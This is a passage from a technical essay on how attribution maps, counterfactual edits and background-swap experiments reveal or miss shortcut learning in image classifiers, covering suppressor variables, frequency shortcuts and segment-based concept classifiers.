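The attribution method probably matters more. Moayeri and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps were much patchier for transformers than for ResNets, so a difference between two networks' maps may come from their designs rather than what they rely on. They acknowledge that another attribution method might have agreed better with the noise test. Kobs and Hotho used a method made for retrieval networks and applied it to a single network design.

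The interventions also measure different things. Noise leaves a region's content partly visible, so a network that can still recognise the water may appear not to rely on it. Swapping the background removes the water entirely.

I think the most important difference is in what the researchers compared.

Kobs and Hotho kept the network design fixed and varied the dataset and the training, so any bias that depends on the design affected all their networks alike. Moayeri and colleagues compared different designs on the same pictures. When they compared classes instead, which keeps the networks fixed, the maps agreed better with the noise test. Region statistics therefore seem safer for comparing groups of pictures, or different ways of training one network, than for comparing designs. However, two studies are limited evidence, and the datasets may also differ in where objects appear in the frame.

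### Counting the edits that change the class

Researchers can also pool interventions by segment name, just as they pool attribution. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, did this the year before they published Segment Attribution Tables. Their program edits one segment of a picture at a time and checks whether the predicted class changes. An edited picture that gets a different class is called a counterfactual. For a segment name $l$, the count is

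$$\text{CoF}(l) = \sum_{x}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{segment } j \text{ of picture } x \text{ is named } l \text{ and editing it changes the class}\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

In the simplest test, each digit from 0 to 9 had its own background colour, and a small network was trained on these images. Changing the background to the next digit's colour changed the prediction, and the table gives a frequency of 100% for every digit. This figure is informative only if it is the percentage of pictures whose prediction changed. The background was the only segment, so it would account for 100% of the counterfactuals even if there were very few. An attribution map could also have shown that the network used the background, but not that it used its colour.

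The percentages in the other tables have different denominators. In a test with horses and zebras, a tenth of the horse pictures in the training set had a watermark. Removing the watermark changed the predicted class in 1.2% of all pictures, the lowest figure among the seven segments listed, but in 24.5% of the pictures where the program detected a watermark, the highest. The same choice arises between absolute and relative aggregation of attribution.

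Banners ranked first by only a small margin, with 23.8% against 21.7% for rocks. The researchers also filled in the watermarks with a generative model but blurred most other segments, so the ranking compares two kinds of edit as well as different segments.

The effect of the edit is clearest in the action photographs. A network trained on them classified 99.4% of the training pictures correctly, but only 21.4% of the test pictures, which had different settings. For climbing, blurring rock produced 46.2% of the counterfactuals. For diving, blurring the three most frequent segments produced only four counterfactuals in total, two of them from water. The network may still have relied on the water, because blurred water looks much like water.

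Replacing a segment makes a bigger change but also adds new content. When the researchers replaced water with grass in pictures of rowing boats, an ImageNet classifier changed its prediction for 68.8% of river segments and 71.5% of sea segments. Grass is evidence for other classes, so part of the effect may come from adding grass rather than removing water. In one picture, the generative model also altered the faces of the people in the boat and put text on the grass.

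Hinns and Martens describe counterfactuals as always faithful because the edited picture gets a different class, but this doesn't establish which property of the edit caused the change. A picture also contributes nothing to the tables if no single edit changes its class, even if one edit reduced the network's confidence from 99% to 55%. Recording the change in the class score would keep that information.

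### Finding sets of parts that are enough

Rathore and Tadepalli's GEPC system identifies which parts of an image are sufficient for a prediction. For each image, it searches for a small set of superpixels that keeps the class score above 90% of its original value when everything else is blurred. The set must be minimal, so removing any superpixel from it brings the score below that limit. An image can have several such sets.

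The program then replaces the superpixels with part names, such as {head, wing}, and looks for a short list of part sets that covers the class. It first picks the set that is sufficient in the most pictures, then the one that is sufficient in the most remaining pictures, and so on.

The percentages beside the part sets depend on this order. Suppose {head, beak} is sufficient in 60 of 100 pictures and {head, wing} in 55, of which 50 are among the first 60. If {tail, foot} is sufficient in 20 others, the program picks {head, beak}, then {tail, foot}, then {head, wing}. The percentage beside {head, wing} is then only 5%, although that set is sufficient in 55% of the pictures.

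Single edits and sufficient sets answer different questions, as two invented bird classifiers show:

| Classifier | Single edits that change the class | Smallest sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both the head and the wing | Head; wing | {head, wing} |
| Needs either the head or the wing | None | {head}; {wing} |

For the second classifier, a Counterfactual Frequency table would be empty, while GEPC would find both parts. However, when a GEPC set includes "wing", only one superpixel of the wing may have been needed. Label errors also accumulate. At the average accuracy of 84%, three superpixels would all be labeled correctly only about 60% of the time if the errors were independent.

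Rathore and Tadepalli note that the same part set may be sufficient for several classes, so it doesn't show how the network tells one bird from another. They also tried rules about the relative position of parts, such as "head above body". They left out relations involving the background because they considered them uninformative, but these relations are worth keeping when looking for shortcuts.

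### Problems with altered images

A network can misclassify an altered image simply because it looks unnatural. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, controlled for this using nine broad ImageNet classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another image, either of the same class or of a random class. Both versions have rough edges and an unfamiliar background, but only the first has a background that fits the object's class.

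The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on ImageNet pictures from the nine classes.

| Training data | Original pictures | Same-class background | Random-class background |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| Nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% |

The second network depends more than twice as much as the first on whether the background fits the class. Replacing a swapped background that fits the class with a random one lowers the score by 14.3 points for the second network and 6.0 for the first. The total drop from the original pictures to random backgrounds doesn't show this difference, because it is similar for both networks (19.9 points for the first and 20.7 for the second) and includes the 13.9 points that the first network loses even when the new background fits the class.

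Xiao and colleagues also report that a network trained on a smaller set needed the background to classify about 35% of pictures correctly, meaning that it got them right originally but wrong with a random background. Its accuracy fell by 32 points with random backgrounds and by 12 points with same-class backgrounds, so the pasting itself probably caused many of the errors counted in the 35%. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. This is a worst-case measure, so it is weak evidence of how a network treats an ordinary background.

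Removing an object causes another problem, because the hole may reveal what was there. When the object was blacked out along its outline, the network trained on the nine classes was still right 55.8% of the time. When a black rectangle covered the object, the network was right 34.0% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Part of the difference may come from the extra background that the rectangle covers, but the silhouette probably helps too. The size of the rectangle also provides some information about the class. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds, which could not have learned about scenery, scored about 23% on pictures without objects.

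Xiao and colleagues also filled the hole with copies of a strip of the background to avoid black rectangles. They chose not to use a generative model because it might have learned to fill a gap in a picture of a flower with an insect.

Redundant cues make interventions underestimate the role of a region. Suppose a network gives a score of 1 if it detects a mane or a watermark, and 0 otherwise. In a picture with both, removing either one alone leaves the score at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Shapley values would give each cue 0.5. An attribution map that highlights the watermark may therefore be right even if removing the watermark has no effect. Removing the suspected cues together as well as separately would reveal the redundancy.

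This may explain another result from RIVAL10. When Moayeri and colleagues greyed out single attributes such as ears or wheels, accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point. They suggest that features people consider informative are not very important to these networks. But a network that can recognise a dog without its ears may still use the ears when they are visible.

Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, found that stronger networks can use the background more by one measure and less by another. They tested 32 networks on 31,801 ImageNet pictures. With a white patch over the object, accuracy was 0.9% for ResNet-18, one of the weaker networks, and 5.9% for the strongest. But when the researchers kept the object and replaced the background with white or a texture, the stronger networks lost less accuracy. Stronger networks can apparently extract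 more from the background when the object is hidden but need it less when the object is visible, and a single attribution share cannot express both facts.

### Training a network to lower its attribution

If attribution on a region reflects reliance, training a network to lower the first should also lower the second. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty to the usual training loss for large gradients in regions that an annotator had marked as irrelevant:

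$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{p} \left( M_{np}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{np}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^2$$

Here $M_{np}$ is 1 if pixel $p$ of picture $n$ is in a marked region and 0 otherwise, $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Ross and colleagues first tested the penalty on tiny images with two equally reliable cues. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and three pixels in the top row all had different colours, while in the other class neither was true. Networks consistently learned the corner rule, but switched to the top row when the penalty covered the corners. When it covered both, accuracy was no better than guessing. A network that still used the corners without this showing in its attribution would have done better, so the result suggests that the penalty reduced reliance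 as well as attribution. Ross and colleagues caution that covering both cues required such a strong penalty that the accuracy figure may be misleading.

In a second test, Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a corner of each handwritten digit. The square's shade identified the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without the penalty, accuracy was 99.6% in training and 55% in the test, compared with 96% on a test without the squares. They report that the penalty overcame the problem.

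The penalty doesn't guarantee this outcome, because a gradient describes only small changes. The squares had ten shades. If a network's output stayed constant near each shade and changed abruptly between shades, its gradient on the square would be zero in every training picture, even though the network depended entirely on the square.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested the link between attribution and reliance more thoroughly in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. The class of their artificial pictures depended on the number of crosses, but during training the position of a small box also identified it. The box's position had the opposite meaning in the test pictures, so an ordinary network ranked nearly all of them the wrong way round. Two gradient penalties prevented this, although training was unstable and the networks never reached the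 best performance. Networks with more attribution on the crosses tended to do better in the test.

One method did not fit the pattern. The researchers trained a network on pictures in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the crosses, so it could not learn what the box meant. The network did well on the test pictures, but its maps still showed attribution on the box.

The link was weak for medical images, where the disease was correlated with the hospital or the angle of the X-ray in training and the correlation changed in the test. The training methods improved performance, but networks whose attribution better matched the expert's mask didn't consistently perform better. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of the errors may not always be confined to one part of the image. For example, a hospital's scanner might change the contrast of the whole picture, including the part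 a doctor would examine. Using IoU to measure attribution could also partly explain the weak link.

Other researchers have compared these penalties with altering the irrelevant region during training. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) found that adding noise to that region made networks overfit to the noise, which lowered their accuracy on ordinary images. Leaving the noise out of a random half of the training batches gave a better balance. In a test on six ImageNet classes, *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) found that training networks to withstand changes in the irrelevant region worked better than penalising attribution, and that combining the two worked considerably better still. *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* (2023) is more favourable to gradient penalties, citing evidence that they prevent networks from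 learning shortcuts and objecting mainly to the computation they require.

If a network was trained with a penalty on attribution to a region, low attribution there is weak evidence that it ignores the region, because it may have learned to lower the attribution while still using the region. Measuring attribution with a different method is a somewhat better check, but changing the image in a way that wasn't used in training, such as swapping the background, is better still.

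## What location leaves out about a model's reasoning

Suppose the masks are exact and every attribution map correctly reports how much each region contributed to the class score. The second assumption is a strong one, as Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows. Under both assumptions, a region statistic would reliably show where the evidence came from, but not how the classifier combined the regions or what information it used from each.

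### Three rules with the same attribution

A hypothetical classifier computes its horse score from two numbers, $h$ for the horse and $w$ for a watermark. Each number is 2 when its region is visible and 0 when it is hidden. The classifier might add the numbers, double the larger one, or multiply them.

| Rule | Both visible | One hidden | Both hidden | Shapley value of each region |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
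| $h + w$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $2\max(h, w)$ | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| $h \times w$ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The Shapley value averages a region's effect over the two orders in which the regions can appear. The second rule is the redundant case from the previous section, where the two cues receive equal credit. Under the third rule, the classifier multiplies, so the first region to appear adds nothing and the second adds 4, and each region again averages 2. The watermark's attribution share is therefore 0.5 under all three rules. But hiding the watermark halves the score under the first rule, leaves it unchanged under the second and reduces it to zero under the third.

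Gradient methods treat the second rule differently. If $h$ is 2 and $w$ is 1.99, a small change to the watermark has no effect, so integrated gradients gives the horse the whole score and the watermark nothing. If the watermark is slightly ahead in half the pictures, the average over the dataset is again an even split, which hides the fact that each picture's score goes entirely to one or the other.

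To tell the rules apart by altering images, an analyst must test both removing the watermark and adding it. Under the three rules, removing it from a horse picture lowers the score by 2, 0 or 4, and adding it to a picture without a horse raises the score by 2, 4 or 0, respectively. An analyst who only removes watermarks will miss one that is redundant when a horse is present, and an analyst who only adds them to pictures without horses will miss one that raises the score only together with a horse. Lapuschkin and colleagues did both in their PASCAL VOC study.

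Four versions of a picture are enough to measure how two regions interact:

$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{horse only}) - f(\text{watermark only}) + f(\text{neither})$$

$I$ is 0 when the classifier adds $h$ and $w$, −4 when it uses the larger one and +4 when it multiplies them. Twelve segments form 66 pairs, and testing all of them takes 79 runs per picture. The analyst should use the class score instead of the probability, because the probability levels off near 1 and can make regions look partly redundant when they are not. For example, if a two-class model adds $h$ and $w$ and converts the sum to a probability, the four probabilities are 0.98, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.50, and $I$ is −0.28 instead of 0.

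Sometimes an image's class depends only on the relation between two regions. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a set of small pictures that each contain a T shape and an L shape on a noisy background. Each shape is either brighter or darker than the background. A picture belongs to one class if both shapes are brighter or both are darker, and to the other if one is brighter and the other darker. Each shape is bright in half the pictures of each class, so the brightness of one shape alone can't be used to predict the label. A good attribution map would highlight both shapes, but it would look much the same for a network that had learned to recognise each shape separately.

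### Regions that cancel noise

A region can also receive high attribution because the classifier uses it to correct a measurement from another region. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish a pale breed of horse from a dark one. The coat's brightness depends on the breed and the light, while the ground's brightness depends only on the light. Relative to the average, the breed adds +1 (pale) or −1 (dark) to the coat's brightness, and the light adds −3, 0 or +3 to the brightness of both the coat and the ground. The best rule is to subtract the ground's brightness from the coat's, which recovers the breed exactly. The table shows a pale horse in three kinds of light.

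| Light | Horse | Ground | Score (horse − ground) | Attribution on horse | Attribution on ground |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dim | −2 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bright | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

In dim light, the ground receives 60% of the absolute attribution, although the ground alone carries no information about the breed. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor because it suppresses noise in another feature. The map correctly reflects the classifier's reliance on the ground. If an analyst replaces the ground with average brightness, the score for the pale horse in dim light falls to −2 and the classifier calls it dark. The classifier also calls the dark horse in bright light pale, so accuracy falls from 100% to 67% if all six combinations are equally common. Because the map and the experiment both show that the classifier uses the ground, an auditor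 might wrongly conclude that it had learned where each breed lives.

The argument comes from a brain research paper, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), which gave an example with two measurement channels. The first channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second 0.04. The best linear classifier reached a correlation of 0.92, but it had to give the nearly uninformative second channel twice the weight of the first.

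Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common attribution methods do in a similar model. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise in the two features and $c$ is the correlation between the noise, the best weights have the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

The suppressor's weight therefore grows with the noise it cancels. In one of the paper's settings, with $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, the two weights are almost equal in size. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and the usual form of SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero score. Pixel flipping, which tests a map by removing features and measuring the damage, does too. The printed formula for integrated gradients contains squares that shouldn't be there, since a linear model's gradient is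 constant, but correcting it doesn't change the conclusion.

Wilming and colleagues hold that a feature is important only if it is statistically associated with the label. By that standard the attribution to the ground is a false positive, although it correctly describes what the classifier computes. This distinction affects how to read the results of *XAI-TRIS*, which scores maps partly by the share of their attribution that falls on the shapes. Clark and colleagues found that popular methods often did no better than random maps or edge detectors. In some of their pictures, however, smoothing makes the noise in neighbouring pixels similar, so a network can use the background to cancel noise on a shape. A map that correctly showed this use of the background would score lower.

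The standard also has trouble with the bright and dark shapes, because neither shape is associated with the label on its own. Clark and colleagues count the shapes as important because they built the label from them, but nobody auditing an ordinary dataset has that information. Showing that a region can't predict the label on its own is therefore not enough to show that it is a suppressor.

Two further checks can help. The first is to change the light over the whole picture. In the horse example, the score would stay the same because the change cancels out, whereas altering the ground alone would change it. The second, based on the correction that Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2013, is to correlate the ground's brightness with the class score across many pictures. The correlation is zero in the example, while a shortcut based on pale or dark ground would produce a clear correlation. Both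 checks require the analyst to guess the relevant property, here brightness.

It is unclear how often this matters in photographs. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) say that suppressors are widespread in real data and suggest lighting, weather and objects that block the view as possible examples in images. These examples are plausible, but demonstrations so far rely mainly on simple equations and constructed pictures. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) warns that a doctor who sees high importance assigned to something unrelated to the disease may wrongly reject a sound model.

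### Colour, texture and shape in one place

A zebra's flank contains stripes, black and white colouring, and part of the animal's outline. A classifier that uses any of these will have attribution on the flank, and the region statistic can be the same whichever one it uses.

Hinns and Martens argue in their work on counterfactuals that different edits to the same segment can show whether a model relies on its colour or its texture. Blurring removes fine texture but keeps the average colour, while shifting the colour keeps the texture and the outline.

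Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, tested a network trained on ten ImageNet classes that include zebras and oxen but not horses. The network gave "zebra" a probability of 99.84% for a picture of a person in zebra-patterned clothes. For a picture of a horse, it gave "ox" 93.73% and "zebra" only 2.11%. A blend of 60% horse and 40% clothes raised "zebra" to 97.26%. The pattern was evidently enough without a zebra's body. This is only one pair of pictures, but attribution maps for "zebra" could not have shown whether the pattern alone was enough.

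### Cues without a location

Some cues don't belong to any region, but a complete attribution map still has to divide the whole score among the pixels. Suppose a classifier's score is the average brightness of the picture. Gradient times input then gives each pixel a score proportional to its own brightness. If a pale horse covers 46% of the picture and is twice as bright as everything else, it receives 63% of the attribution, and its size-corrected score is 0.31. The classifier can't distinguish a horse from a fence, even though this score suggests that it picks out the horse.

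Average brightness is the simplest case of a frequency. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns:

$$x(p,q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v} F(u,v)\, e^{2\pi i (up + vq)/n}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ give a pixel's position in an image $n$ pixels wide and high, $N$ is the number of pixels, and $F(u,v)$ is the strength of the wave with frequencies $u$ and $v$. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, and high frequencies describe fine detail. Each wave covers the whole image with equal strength, so a mask can't isolate it.

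Wang and colleagues tested whether networks rely on small sets of frequencies. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time from the images and recorded how much the network's loss increased. They then filtered every test image to keep only the 5% of frequencies whose removal had increased the loss most, and ran the network again. The table shows some results for ResNet18.

| Class | Recognised, original pictures | Recognised, 5% of frequencies | Other pictures given this class, 5% of frequencies |
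|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zebra | 96% | 80% | 12% |
| Siamese cat | 98% | 80% | 4% |
| Container ship | 94% | 54% | 19% |
| Ox | 92% | 2% | 3% |
| Wagon | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers look for classes with high values in both of the last two columns, and conclude that the network had learned frequency shortcuts for zebras and container ships. The zebra result is persuasive, because the network still recognised four fifths of the zebras and seldom labelled other pictures as zebras. A high rate of false alarms is harder to interpret. A network may assign any strange-looking picture to one particular class, which would then have high values in both columns. This could explain why a network trained on pictures with altered textures, when tested with the frequencies for Siamese cats, labelled 98% of the cats correctly but also labelled 55% of the other pictures as Siamese cats.

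Removing frequencies one at a time can also mislead, because two frequencies that can replace each other will both seem unimportant. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) therefore searched for combinations of frequencies. They found frequency shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers trained on the full ImageNet benchmark. Most of the shortcuts corresponded to textures. Models with these shortcuts could still accurately classify new photographs that kept the textures, but the shortcuts hindered recognition of drawings and other artistic renditions. Whether such a cue is a problem therefore depends on the pictures the classifier will be used on.

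### Four claims and the evidence for them

"The attribution falls on the watermark" does not mean the same thing as "the model recognises horses by the watermark", though papers often treat the two as equivalent. At least four different claims are involved, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim about a region or cue X | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Attribution falls on X more than chance would predict | Size-corrected scores, compared picture by picture with control maps |
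| The output depends on X | Edits that remove X and edits that add it, compared with similar edits elsewhere |
| That dependence is a shortcut | Evidence that X predicts the label in the training data but not in the intended use, and that errors increase when X and the label disagree |
| The model infers the class from X by a particular rule | Correct predictions for new pictures on which rival rules would disagree |

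High attribution is neither necessary nor sufficient for the output to depend on a region. Suppose a classifier's horse score is the larger of two numbers, one computed from the horse and the other from a watermark. If the watermark's number is slightly smaller, the watermark gets no gradient attribution, but it would still produce nearly the same score if the horse were absent. Analysts should therefore run the edits on suspicious regions even if their attribution is low.

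Calling a dependence a shortcut requires facts about the world that neither the attribution map nor the network contains. In the example with the two breeds, the output depends on the ground, but this would remain useful anywhere the light affects the horse and the ground equally. Haufe and colleagues (2026) make the same point about a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using the attribute to judge applicants or to remove the attribute's influence from other information. Reference models like those in OSCAR can show whether a pattern of attribution goes beyond what the task requires, but someone still has to decide what counts as legitimate evidence.

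A claim about the rule a network follows is the strongest kind of claim and needs the most specific tests. If the network calls anything with zebra stripes a zebra, and only those things, it should give that label to striped clothes and a striped sofa but not to a zebra with its stripes smoothed away. The zebra without stripes is needed to distinguish this rule from "stripes or a zebra's outline", since both rules give the same result for striped clothes. Many rules will agree on any finite set of pictures, so even a rule that passes its tests is established only for the kinds of picture tested.

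### When location is enough

An auditor can reasonably reply that most of this is unnecessary. A copyright watermark should not affect whether a network labels a picture "horse", whether the network adds it to other evidence, multiplies it with that evidence or reads the letters. Once an experiment confirms that the output depends on the watermark, the auditor can crop it out or retrain the network on pictures in which it does not predict the label, and knowing how the network uses it would add little. For this purpose, a region statistic is a good way to decide which regions to test, and it need only be accurate enough to rank the watermark near the top.

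I find this convincing for watermarks, but less so for the rulers that doctors place beside skin lesions. A ruler might be a shortcut if doctors measure suspicious lesions more often, but it could also help a classifier work out the lesion's true size. A lesion 60 pixels wide measures 6 mm if the ruler shows 10 pixels per millimetre, and 3 mm if it shows 20. A classifier that used the ruler this way would be using it as a doctor does, and would perform worse without it. I don't know of evidence that any skin classifier has learned to do this, but attribution on the ruler could not rule it out.

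Finding that a network depends on something irrelevant is enough to justify action, but attribution that falls on a striped animal doesn't rule out such a dependence. The network may be responding to a texture that striped clothes share, or to a property of the whole picture.

### Classifiers built from segments

Another approach is to build a classifier whose score is a sum of contributions from named regions, so that nobody has to estimate them afterwards. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, do this with a system called SEG-MIL-CBM. Existing programs first choose words that fit the picture, find the matching regions and cut them out. A network then processes each segment separately and converts it into a list of activations for concepts such as colours and body parts. From these it calculates a score $g_{i,y}$ for segment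 $i$ and class $y$. It also gives each segment a weight $\alpha_{i,y}$, and the weights for a class add up to 1. The class score is

$$\ell_y = \sum_i \alpha_{i,y}\, g_{i,y}$$

With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and segment scores of 5, 2 and −1, the contributions are 3, 0.6 and −0.1, and the class score is their sum, 3.5. These contributions are the actual terms in the calculation, so no attribution method has to estimate them. Each segment's score depends only on that segment, and one segment can affect another's contribution only through the shared weights and an optional adjustment for size. This makes the rule for combining regions much simpler than in an ordinary network.

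The contributions still don't show what would happen if a segment were missing. Suppose three segments each score 3 and have equal weights, so each contributes 1 to a total of 3. If two of them disappear, the remaining one gets all the weight and the total is still 3. The researchers' tests on bird pictures show similar redundancy. When they set the five highest-ranked segments to zero, the predicted species changed in only 22.2% of pictures. Setting random segments of the same area to zero changed it in 15.7%, so the ranking is informative, but the area removed accounts for much of the effect.

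The design also does not prevent shortcuts. Eisenberg and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, a benchmark of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 72.0%, compared with 60.0% for an ordinary network. Two training methods that directly target such groups reached 86.0% and 92.9%, but they do not provide explanations. In a separate check on 1,000 pictures, accuracy in the worst group rose from 70.5% to 78.1% when the classifier received only the foreground segments. The classifier had therefore been using the background in a way that lowered its accuracy, even though the contributions to its predictions could be inspected.

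A deep network still produces the scores inside each segment. The concept names are meant to explain those scores, but the evidence for the names is modest. On a measure of how well the concepts matched the birds' annotated attributes, the system scored 18.4, against 17.1 for a simpler way of attaching names and 11.2 for random attributes. Removing the training step that ties activations to names made no clear difference to accuracy on Waterbirds. Eisenberg and colleagues describe the explanation as a trace of the model's evidence and do not claim that it recovers the causes in the scene. For example, with the two breeds of horse, a classifier of this kind could subtract the ground's brightness from the horse's and report each contribution correctly, but a reader would still need to know about the light to understand why the ground contributed.
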